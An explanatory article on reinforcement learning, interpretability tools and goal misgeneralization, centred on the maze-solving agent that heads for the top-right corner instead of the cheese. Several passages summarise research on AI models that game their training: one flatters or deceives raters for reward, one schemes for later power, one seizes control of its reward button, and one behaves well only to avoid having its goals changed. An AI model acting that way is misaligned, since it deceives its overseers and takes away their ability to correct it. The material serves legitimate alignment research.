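# What reinforcement-learned agents internally pursue: the interpretability evidence

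## How reward shapes a network, and how researchers look inside it

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial neural network by scoring what it does. The network acts, usually in a game or a simulated world, and a program assigns a number to the outcome. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. Developers have used the method to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and now use it in the later stages of training language models.

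The reward is a number that determines which behaviour training strengthens, but it does not determine what the finished network aims at, if it aims at anything. A network that always walked to a piece of cheese during training may have come to pursue the cheese, the part of the maze where the cheese lay, or the reward that came with both, or it may have learned habits that involve no aim. As long as the cheese stays where it was, all of these produce the same behaviour. Researchers have therefore begun to examine the numbers inside trained networks. Most of this work concerns small game-playing agents: one that solves mazes, one that collects keys, and one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

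### The training loop

An agent chooses actions, and its environment is everything those actions affect. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward, a single number that is often zero. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines an agent whose observation is a colour image of a maze, 64 by 64 pixels in size. The agent can move in any of four directions or stay still. Reaching the cheese ends the episode (one run through one maze), and the training program records a reward of 10. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent's network on 100,000 randomly generated mazes over 200 million steps, always with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

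Most moves in a maze earn no immediate reward. To credit early moves for a later success, training algorithms use the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. If reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and γ is 0.99, a move made twenty steps before the one that reaches it has a return of 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2.

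The policy network turns an observation into probabilities over the actions, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. Many agents also have a value head, or critic, an extra output trained to predict the return from the current situation. In agents that work from images, the two outputs commonly share weights, according to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so what the network learns for one can help with the other. Whether the policy uses anything like predicted return when it acts is an empirical question.

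The simplest rule for changing the weights is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for a broad class of networks. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a modern version. Leaving aside a discount factor on later steps, the contribution of one step t is:

θ ← θ + α · (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

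Here θ stands for the weights, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, aₜ, in situation sₜ. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable in that situation. Gₜ is the return that followed. The baseline b(sₜ) is the return expected in that situation, usually as predicted by the value head, and α is the learning rate, a small constant. The update makes the action more likely if the return was above the baseline, makes it less likely if the return was below, and changes nothing if the two were equal.

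Grosse and Ba's university lecture *Policy Gradient* compares this rule with ordinary supervised training, in which somebody supplies the correct answer. The two rules have the same form, except that reinforcement learning replaces the correct answer with the action the agent took and multiplies the update by the reward. Later algorithms keep this core. Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can shift in one update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the development from REINFORCE through PPO to the training of language models on human feedback and to reasoning models.

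Reward thus enters the rule as part of a multiplier on the weight change, while π depends only on the weights and the observation. In Williams's description, input reaches the network, activity passes through it, the output goes out for evaluation, and the reward arrives only afterwards, as a signal for adjusting weights. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, count the computation of reward as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. Some designers add past rewards to the observation, but usually the network never receives them. The maze agent receives an image of the maze, while the training program records the +10. After training, deleting the reward signal would not change how the network acts.

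Williams also proved that the average REINFORCE step never points away from higher expected reward. The proof assumes that the environment draws its inputs from one fixed distribution, which for the maze agent is mazes with cheese at the top right. The theorem is also about how much reward the weights earn, and many different internal computations can earn the same amount.

### A worked example

A policy with only two weights shows how this leaves the network's aim open. Suppose an agent at a junction can take the action "go" or stay put, and that it goes with probability

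p = sigmoid(w₁ · cheese + w₂ · corner)

where "cheese" is 1 if cheese lies ahead and 0 if not, "corner" is 1 if the top-right corner lies ahead and 0 if not, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5 whatever lies ahead.

Now both features are present, the agent happens to go, and a reward of 10 arrives. For a policy of this form, without a baseline, Williams's rule changes each weight by α · r · (1 − p) · x, where r is the reward and x is the feature attached to that weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The probability of "go" then depends on what lies ahead:

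| What lies ahead | Weighted sum | Probability of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and corner | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| Cheese only | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Corner only | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

Training has made the agent more likely to go, but it has not favored cheese over corner or corner over cheese. More training of the same kind would not change that. A second rewarded "go" adds 0.269 to each weight, bringing both to 0.769, and the weights stay equal after any number of updates because the two features always appear together. They can diverge only if the agent encounters one feature without the other. If, after the first update, the agent met cheese without the corner, went, and again got a reward of 10, w₁ would rise by 0.378 and w₂ would stay at 0.5.

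Factors other than reward can also break the tie. Suppose the corner enters the network at strength 2 instead of 1, perhaps because it is easier to pick out in the image. The first update adds 1.0 to w₂ and 0.5 to w₁. Afterwards, the corner alone produces "go" with probability 0.881 and the cheese alone with probability 0.622, even though the rewards were identical. A real network has to learn its features from pixels, so its architecture and earlier learning can easily favour one feature over another.

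The alignment researcher Alexander Turner makes the general point in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training that selects for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that preceded it. Turner withdrew this in November 2022 as not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The two-weight policy supports the correction because both weights were zero when the agent acted, so neither feature influenced its choice, and both weights still grew.

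### Proxies, goal representations and action tendencies

Here, a proxy is a feature of the environment, such as an object or a place, that went with reward during training. The cheese and the corner are both proxies in the maze, and Mini and colleagues class both as "historical reward proxies". The cheese counts as a proxy even though the designers meant the agent to find it, because the reward itself is a number in the training program and the cheese is an object in the maze that accompanied it. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of something other than what the reward was meant to teach. An agent that navigates skilfully to an empty corner is an example, but one that blunders into walls isn't, because its behaviour isn't competent.

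An internal state is a goal representation if it stands for a target and changing it redirects behaviour toward another target. A record of the cheese's position that nothing downstream uses would not qualify, and neither would a switch that changed the agent's speed but not its destination. An action tendency is a learned link from situation to action that involves no represented target. The two-weight policy has only action tendencies. Cheese ahead raises the chance of "go", but the policy has no internal representation of a destination.

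Psychologists have long drawn a similar line between goals and habits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews how they test for it. An experimenter moves the water in a rat's maze. If the rat stops running to the old place with minimal further training, the experimenter takes this as evidence of a goal representation, and if it keeps running there, of a habit. The test relies on the fact that a goal, unlike a habit, combines with new knowledge about the world. Abel and Ho also expect goals to organize behaviour rationally, which the definition above does not require, so an internal marker that pulls an agent toward a place would count as a goal representation here even if the agent took a poor route.

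Abel and Ho's main proposal is to separate the form of a goal representation from what it refers to, as linguists separate a sentence's syntax from its meaning. They argue that a reward of "7" means nothing on its own. In their account, rewards are the elementary symbols, values are compounds built from them, and both refer to a preference ordering over policies (ways of behaving). Doubling every reward changes the symbols but not the ordering. In their everyday example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same thing, but the second is easier to plan with. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) similarly defines goals as preferences over distributions of experience.

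The distinction matters because researchers looking for goals inside a network find forms and have to work out what they refer to. Suppose one array of numbers in the maze agent always peaks where the cheese is. The peak might stand for the cheese, the place where episodes end, or the place where reward is due, since these were all the same place in training. Different forms can also favour the same routes. An agent that compared routes by predicted return would rank those in a training maze the same way as one that compared them by distance to the cheese, because the return is a reward of 10 discounted once for every step of delay. Their rankings would differ only if the cheese and the reward were in different places.

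### Channels and four tools

Behaviour alone often cannot show what goal an agent has. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that there is still no established method for attributing goals to artificial agents. They point out that an agent that fails to reach a target may have the goal but lack the ability, and that a system with an unwanted goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal.

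Researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes on its way from an observation to an action. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed after training. The game-playing agents are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. One filter's responses form a grid called a channel, which is laid out like the image. Mini and colleagues found 128 channels about halfway through the maze network, each with 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in all. Because channels keep the image's layout, a high number near the top right of a channel usually concerns something near the top right of the maze, and a person can often guess by eye what a channel responds to. Such guesses need testing, and researchers have four main tools for it.

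A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen concept from the activations. To look for the position of the cheese, a researcher records activations on many mazes, labels each with the true position, trains the probe on some of the mazes, and tests it on the rest. Accurate predictions on the remaining mazes show that the activations contain the position in a form the probe can read, but not that the network uses it.

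Ablation removes a set of activations, usually by setting them to zero or to their average over many inputs, and then runs the rest of the network as usual. If behaviour changes, the network depended on those activations in some way, but the change does not show what information they carried. If behaviour stays the same, the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Resampling replaces some activations with those the network produced on a different input. In the procedure Mini and colleagues describe, the researcher runs the network on maze B, saves the chosen activations, then runs it on maze A with the saved activations in place of its own. This is more informative than ablation because the researcher can choose how the two mazes differ. If B has different walls but the cheese is in the same position, resampling a channel that carries only the cheese's position should leave behaviour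 on A unchanged. If B has its cheese elsewhere, the agent should act as though the cheese had moved. Resampling can therefore show which difference between two inputs affects behaviour through a channel, but it cannot separate properties that differ together in every pair the researcher tries.

A steering vector is a difference between two sets of activations, which the researcher adds or subtracts during a run to change behaviour. Mini and colleagues obtained one by running the network on the same maze with and without cheese:

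cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

The researchers then added a multiple of this vector to the network's activations at later steps (a multiple of −1 subtracts it). If behaviour shifts as predicted, adding the vector is enough to influence the choice of action, but the network may not rely on it without this intervention.

Probing, resampling and steering all start from a concept the researcher has already thought of and can vary. Researchers can easily move the cheese, but expected reward is harder to vary by itself, because a network that never receives reward as an input can only estimate it from what is visible in the observation.

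## Three accounts of what a trained agent pursues

Published arguments offer three accounts of what researchers might find inside a trained network. On the reward account, the agent pursues reward itself. On the proxy account, it pursues things that coincided with reward in training, such as the cheese. On the no-goal account, it has only tendencies to take certain actions, which look purposeful from outside.

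An example from Turner's 2022 essay on reward shows how the three accounts differ. A person trains a robot to clear up trash by pressing a reward button each time it drops a piece in the can. Suppose the trained robot later finds the button unguarded. A robot that pursues reward presses it and ignores the trash. A robot that pursues cleared-up trash has no reason to press it. A robot with only action tendencies might do nothing in particular, because training never linked buttons to any action. Turner uses such choices to define a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward internally, so behaviour alone would not show what the network represents.

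The word "goal" also causes some confusion. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states from success metrics. On all three accounts, reward is a success metric because it determines how training changes the weights. The accounts differ on which target state, if any, the trained agent acts to bring about.

### The argument that training produces reward-seekers

Training strengthens whatever earns reward. An agent that pursues a proxy earns reward only when the proxy and the reward favour the same behaviour, and in long and varied training they will sometimes favour different behaviour. An agent that works out which behaviour will earn reward, and does that, loses no reward in those cases.

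Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) develops this argument with an imaginary model called Alex, which a company trains with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. When the human raters are mistaken about a fact and Alex knows better, repeating their mistake earns more reward than correcting it. A model that aimed at high ratings would therefore earn more reward than one that was simply honest. Cotra calls aiming at the ratings "playing the training game". She thinks this advantage would remain with better raters, because they would have blind spots too. Honesty could earn as much reward only if training contained no situation in which the model could see that dishonesty would earn more. Cotra argues that training favours this strategy, but she leaves open whether Alex would follow it out of a desire for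 reward or for some other reason.

How much the advantage matters depends on how often the proxy fails. Suppose success in an episode earns a reward of 10 and the proxy misleads the agent in one episode out of 100. An agent that pursues the proxy earns an average of 9.9 per episode, while one that pursues reward earns 10. Over millions of episodes, the updates from those rare failures can weaken the agent's pursuit of the proxy. If the proxy never fails, both agents earn 10 and the updates favour neither. The cheese was a proxy that never failed. The top-right corner was slightly less reliable, since the cheese was not always in the corner itself.

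The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), calls an agent that pursues reward a "reward-on-the-episode seeker". It values doing well by some part of the reward process for its own sake, as an engineer might care about her performance reviews rather than the widgets she makes. He defines an episode as the period over which training puts pressure on the agent, so training does not penalize it for ignoring anything later. Carlsmith agrees with Turner that the form of the training algorithm does not determine what the model pursues. He still thinks it natural to favour goals close to reward, because they lead to highly rewarded behaviour and because developers can create situations where many other goals lead to poorly rewarded behaviour. For example, they can put a model driven by curiosity in a situation where following its curiosity earns no reward, and training will then penalize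 it for doing so.

Enough pressure of this kind could select a sort of goal that is vastly outnumbered. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it seeks reward only as a means to later power, and he imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one. A hundred weight updates would offset that imbalance if each halved the number of goals still possible. But an update can rule out a goal only if that goal leads to different behaviour in training. Developers can easily set up training situations where pursuing curiosity and pursuing reward lead to different behaviour, but the maze agent's training had none that did this for cheese and reward.

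*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, restates the argument in terms of selection. An action leads to reward, reward leads the training algorithm to reinforce whatever produced the action, and reinforcement gives that internal pattern more influence over the deployed model's behaviour. A motivation aimed at any late step in this sequence will do well in training. Redwood considers such motivations plausible partly because they are simple. A single goal works in every task, so training can reinforce it in every task. Schemers also have to reason that earning reward now will bring them power later, and this reasoning may fade if it doesn't improve performance in training. Instead of reward, a model might seek deployment or the return on each individual action. When the only reward arrives at the end of an episode, an agent that seeks the return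 on its current action behaves just like one that seeks the reward for the whole episode.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an advanced agent that plans in an unknown environment and must learn its goal from data. If people send a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

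Every reward the trash robot has received so far followed both a piece of trash going into the can and a press of the button. The robot can test which of the two explains the reward by pressing the button while the trash is still on the floor, and the reward will arrive. No experiment can show the robot that a reward arrived but didn't count, because the arrival of reward is its only evidence of what counts. An agent that reasons this way has an incentive to take control of how reward reaches it.

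The argument applies to agents that form hypotheses about their reward and plan accordingly. For some designs, the reward account is true by definition, and Turner accepts this for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Researchers disagree about how many practical algorithms resemble AIXI. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner's essay concerns algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO, the algorithm used to train the maze agent. PPO does not build a comparison of predicted rewards into the finished policy, so the maze agent makes such a comparison only if its network has learned to.

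### Whether a game agent can represent reward

Neither Cotra nor Carlsmith has small game-playing agents in mind. Cotra ranks systems by situational awareness, roughly their understanding of themselves and of the outside forces that shape them. Computer-controlled video game characters rank lowest, showing no sign of awareness of anything beyond the game. Above them she places the language model GPT-3, whose knowledge of language models was superficial and inconsistent, then mice, dogs and schoolchildren, and finally Alex. Carlsmith includes understanding of the training process in his definition, though he allows in a footnote that a badly confused model could value something close to reward while believing it is a giraffe.

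The maze agent cannot have a concept of reward in this full sense, because it sees only the maze. Its network could still contain an estimate of return, which the value head learns to predict. If that estimate determined the agent's direction, the agent would come close to what Redwood calls a seeker of return on the action.

Redwood adds that such an agent need not reason about return at every step, because most of the reasoning can be "cached". This makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because if all of the reasoning were cached, a researcher looking inside the network would find only ready-made responses, just as in an agent with only action tendencies.

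Behavioural tests have a related difficulty, because the maze agent never receives its reward as an input. To offer the agent a choice between cheese and reward, the experimenter would need a visible sign of reward, such as a lamp that was lit during training wherever reward was available. But the lamp would be another object correlated with reward, so an agent that followed it might still be pursuing a proxy.

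Training does not fully determine what a larger, reward-seeking model pursues, just as it did not determine whether the maze agent pursued the cheese or the corner. Carlsmith describes the reward process as a series of parts, including the sensor data, the evaluation, the stored number and the weight update, which are closely correlated in training. He warns that models that value different parts might behave very differently in new situations.

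The simplicity argument also applies differently to large and small networks. Carlsmith estimates that if a large model already has 2⁵⁰ concepts, singling one out as a goal takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion, so a slightly simpler goal saves almost no parameters. A small network has to detect the cheese anyway to find it, but it would first have to develop a concept of reward from images that never show it. A goal of getting reward also includes no knowledge of how to get it, so a reward-seeking maze agent would need all the route-finding ability of a cheese-seeking one, plus something that linked reward to places in the maze.

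### The argument for proxies

Turner's case for proxies is based on what an agent is thinking about when it receives reward. A person going out for pizza thinks about friends, the way to the restaurant and how to pay. If the taste of the pizza acts as a reward, learning strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, which were about pizza and friends. The person becomes more inclined to seek reward only if they were already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Critics reply that an agent might happen to think about reward early in training, and that training would then strengthen the thought. Turner asks why this would happen, any more than an agent that clears up trash in a blue room would learn to do it for the sake of the blue walls.

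The pizza example relies on Turner's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, which he later withdrew. His corrected version gives less reason to rule out reward as a target, but no particular reason to expect it to be one.

Turner also denies that selection for reward must produce pursuit of reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of an organism's genes, but did not produce creatures that aim at it. The analogy shows that selection for a quantity can fail to produce pursuit of it, but not how often this happens. Some theorems guarantee that learning reaches the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that they assume the agent tries every action, which would soon destroy a real agent.

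*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of posts, built a wider theory on these ideas. A shard is an influence on decisions that forms through reinforcement and becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2022), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The person's reward centre responds, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time this produces a shard that favours friendship and becomes active in suitable situations. Several shards can be active at once, each favouring some plans and opposing others.

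The theory began with human values, but *Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) presents it as a research programme on reinforcement-learning agents in general, which aims to explain how an agent's reinforcement schedule relates to the values it learns. If the theory is right, we would expect the maze agent to have separate influences for the cheese and for the top-right region, with strengths that vary from maze to maze. The theory is easier to test on artificial agents than on people, because researchers can reconstruct an agent's entire training and check whether the influences they find match it, while nobody has a record of every rewarding event in a person's life.

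In a rival version of the proxy account, an agent learns one unintended goal instead of several. Carlsmith's taxonomy includes models that have learned a "proxy goal", by which he means a goal that is neither reward nor what the developers reward. His sense of the term is narrower than the one used here. He assumes that these models make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. One of his examples, from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is a hypothetical robot that its developers train to go to place A but that aims to go to place B. It goes to A during training so that training won't change its goal and it can go to B afterwards.

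The argument for a single goal is that one goal can guide behaviour in every situation, while an agent with two targets may waste moves between them. In the maze, however, being drawn to both the cheese and the top-right region would not have reduced an agent's reward during training, so no update would have pushed it to drop one. Carlsmith says that his assumption of goal-directedness is not innocuous, and he distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness.

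### What would stop a capable agent from pursuing reward

Turner does not deny that a capable agent will probably learn how its rewards come about, but he argues that this knowledge will usually come too late to supply the agent's main motive. By then the trash robot already cares about clearing up trash. It can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and that it would then clear up less trash, so it leaves the button alone. Similarly, Turner thinks people usually decline to pursue pure reward because they care about other things, such as their dogs, and would stop caring about those things if they pursued it.

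A robot may be able to discover that the button brings reward before it can foresee how pressing the button would change its later behaviour. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee this, which implies that the outcome depends on how people arrange the training. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which reverses the expected order. Turner acknowledged this in a 2025 addition to the essay, writing that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

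An agent that understands training and values something other than reward may also seek reward as a means to an end. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who cares only about composing music, but whose employer has connected her brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make her better at making widgets. She might make excellent widgets to keep the machine from altering her love of music. An agent like her pursues a proxy but behaves during training like one that pursues reward. Pope suggests that an agent might also seize the button to prevent changes to its values, which an observer could easily mistake for reward-seeking.

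These complications hardly affect the maze agent, which never observes its reward process. Evidence that it pursues cheese would support the proxy account for similar agents, but it would not show that early values keep a more capable agent from starting to pursue reward.

### The argument that there is no goal to find

Writers on this subject mostly set aside the no-goal account. Carlsmith mentions the internal objectives that training creates "if any", then discusses only models that have them. Redwood gives the fullest description of the account in its discussion of what it calls kludges. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, which develops the ideas behind *Fitness-Seekers*, describes a kludge as a set of motivations tailored to the training situations, such as hardcoding the answers to test cases and flattering the user. An ideal kludge would behave in training exactly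 as an ideal reward-seeker would.

A kludge is technically a set of proxies, each of which the model pursues for its own sake, but the narrower the proxies are, the less there is to pursue. A rule such as "when a test looks like this, write that answer" only links a situation to an action, and a kludge made entirely of such rules would have no goals.

The no-goal account has much in its favour. The policy-gradient update changes the probabilities of actions in situations, and it doesn't require the agent to represent a target. Turner himself recommends thinking of trained agents as carrying out behaviours that past reinforcement has built. He imagines that the trash robot might learn to run a grabbing routine whenever trash appears near the centre of its view, without representing a tidy room. When shards are this simple, shard theory and the no-goal account describe the same agent. Cotra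 notes that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota and StarCraft, arguably memorized many move sequences and low-level tactics because they had played many more games than any human.

How such an agent behaves in a new situation depends on how broad its tendencies are. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that a model with a kludge tuned to its training is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently. For example, on an open 10-by-10 grid, an agent and a target can be placed in 100 × 99 = 9,900 arrangements. If the target was always in the same block of 25 squares during training, the agent encountered at most 25 × 99 = 2,475 of them. An agent that had memorized one move for each arrangement it encountered would have no move for the other 7,425. An agent that stored the target's position and moved closer to it would handle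 all 9,900 with one rule.

Success in unfamiliar arrangements is evidence against memorized moves, but not against broader rules such as "step toward anything yellow", which works wherever the yellow target is. If some internal state marks the position of the yellow object, and changing that state sends the agent elsewhere, then the state is a goal representation, however simple the rule. Defenders of the no-goal account have to predict that researchers will find no such state. Otherwise the account would fit any behaviour, since a defender could always propose another rule after seeing the result.

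Failures are informative too, but an agent can consistently end up in the same place without having that place as a goal. On an open board, an agent that only tended to move up and to the right would reach the top-right corner without representing it. A maze is a better test because the route to the corner often leads down or left for a while, so an agent with only a fixed tendency to go up and right would get stuck in a dead end.

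### What each account predicts

More than one account can be true of the same network. Carlsmith allows for models with mixed motivations, and Redwood expects the boundaries between its categories to be blurry in practice. A network might pursue cheese in some mazes and act out of habit in others. The table describes the pure cases, for a game agent whose weights no longer change, and lists the two versions of the proxy account separately. When the reward is separated from a proxy, such an agent can follow the reward only if its observation shows where the reward now is, so the last column assumes that the observation shows this.

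| Account | What researchers should find inside the network | What editing it should do | What should happen when reward and proxy come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues reward | An estimate of expected return that influences the choice of action, whichever object the return comes from | Raising the estimate for a place should draw the agent there, even if it contains no familiar object | The agent goes where the observation indicates reward and ignores the old proxy |
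| The agent pursues several proxies, as in shard theory | Separate representations of several targets, whose influence varies with the situation | Altering one should change the pull of that target and leave the pull of the others in place | The agent goes to one of the proxies, and which one depends on the situation |
| The agent pursues one proxy | A single representation of a target that guides behaviour in every situation | Moving it should redirect the agent's whole route | The agent makes its way competently to the same proxy each time |
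| The agent has no goal | Detectors for features of the situation, linked to actions, with no state that stands for a destination | Edits should change individual moves without producing a coherent route to a new place | Familiar situations trigger the old moves, and in unfamiliar ones the agent stalls, loops or drifts |

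## Where the maze agent goes when the cheese is moved

The three accounts make different predictions only when the proxy no longer coincides with the reward. To create such cases, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on simple video games, then moved or swapped objects in the games. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and one of its maze agents later became the main subject of interpretability work on what such agents pursue.

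### Coins, gems and keys

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They then made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. It passed through the wall and kept going all 114 times it got that far. An agent can tend to move right without representing a target, so this result fits the no-goal account as well as the proxy-goal account.

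An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. A separate replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. So a high success rate is weak evidence that an agent seeks the coin, unless the agent has to go out of its way to get it.

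Langosco and colleagues ran two experiments in mazes. In one, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and the agent still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. In the other, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position could not serve as a proxy. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line lay on the way.

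In the fourth experiment, the proxy was collecting keys, which was useful but not sufficient for reward. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displays at the top right of the screen.

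To decide whether such behaviour counts as pursuit of a goal, Langosco and colleagues propose calculating whether a path more likely came from an agent pursuing some goal or from an arbitrary rule linking situations to actions. In a small grid world, a path that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-pursuing agent, while a memorized route that failed when the starting point changed had a probability of 0.067. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it cannot show whether the game-playing networks themselves pursue goals.

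More varied training reduced the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved behaviour on the test levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins wherever they were placed.

### The maze network and its sister networks

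Langosco and colleagues trained a series of networks with the cheese in a random free square of a region at the top right of the maze, and made the region larger from one network to the next. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, agents trained on larger regions found it more often, but they kept using location as a proxy until the training region was quite large.

For the network that Mini and colleagues studied, the five-by-five region covered a fifth of each side of the 25-by-25 grid, similar to the last fifth of a CoinRun level where the coins were placed. Yet this agent did not learn to fetch cheese from everywhere. The layout of the games may explain the difference. A CoinRun agent passes close to most coins on its way to the end, so an attraction to nearby coins is enough to collect them. In a maze, the agent often has to leave the route to the corner and walk down a side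 passage to reach the cheese.

The network was one of 15 that had the same design and amount of training and differed only in the cheese region, which ranged from a single square to 15 by 15. Each has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and chooses every move from the current image alone. The agent starts at the bottom left. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares.

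The networks trained on one-by-one and two-by-two regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five area. The network trained on a five-by-five region went to distant cheese in some mazes, ignored it and headed for the top right in others, and reached neither in a few. Even with no cheese in the maze, it often stopped short of the corner. In their first write-up, Mini and colleagues admitted that they had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had at first dismissed behavior that didn't fit as exceptions.

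### Predicting the choice

To find out what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the top-right corner, the researchers looked for mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the two separate. A maze has no decision square if the cheese lies on the way to the corner, and reaching the cheese there would be as uninformative as collecting the coin by accident in CoinRun.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

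The team then used logistic regression, which gives each feature of a maze a weight, called a coefficient, and computes a probability from the weighted features, just as the two-weight policy did for "go". They tried 11 features. Ten were distances between landmarks, measured either as steps along a path through the maze or as a straight line that ignores walls. Using three of these distances, the regression predicted the outcome in held-out mazes with 82.4% accuracy, making over a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome.

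| Distance | Accuracy when used alone | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Path from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% |

All three coefficients were negative, so the agent was less likely to take the cheese as each distance grew. The distance from cheese to corner mattered most. In one maze, the agent made a four-step detour to pick up cheese near the corner. In another, it did not make a two-step detour for cheese farther from the corner, even though that cheese was closer to the agent both by path and in a straight line.

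The effect of straight-line distance is the one Turner proposed testing before the project began. Discounted return does not predict this effect, because discounting depends only on the number of steps. Suppose that at one decision square the cheese is ten squares up and ten to the right, which is 20 steps away along the path and 14.1 squares away in a straight line. In another maze, the cheese is two squares up from the decision square but behind a wall, and the way round also takes 20 steps. Going to the cheese has the same return in both mazes.

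An agent that maximized return would always choose the cheese, because the empty corner gives no reward. If it wrongly expected some reward at the corner too, it would compare the lengths of the two paths, including any detours around walls. Straight-line distance would not affect its choice once path length was known. A shard, by contrast, becomes active in situations that resemble those in which it formed, and cheese that looks close resembles the cheese the agent was rewarded for reaching in the past. The team had therefore expected straight-line distance to affect the agent's choice even after accounting for path length.

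### The collinearity objection

The first write-up described a regression with four features, which reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for always guessing the same outcome. A reader rightly objected that the features were strongly correlated. The path and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese, for example, had a correlation of 0.886. When two features are this correlated, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little change in its predictions, and even the sign of a coefficient may mislead.

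In response, the team repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, using the six distances that each predicted better than a constant guess. They kept only the three whose coefficients never changed sign. They also fitted regressions using 200 random subsets of the six distances, and Mini and colleagues report that the three coefficients did not change sign there either.

The team eventually dropped the fourth feature of the original regression, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. Its coefficient had been positive, meaning that the farther the agent was from the corner, the more likely it seemed to choose the cheese. The team had predicted the opposite and said they were confused. One reader found the result natural, since a distant corner takes more effort to reach. But on its own, this distance predicted slightly worse than constant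 guessing, and the team concluded that the effect was a statistical artefact.

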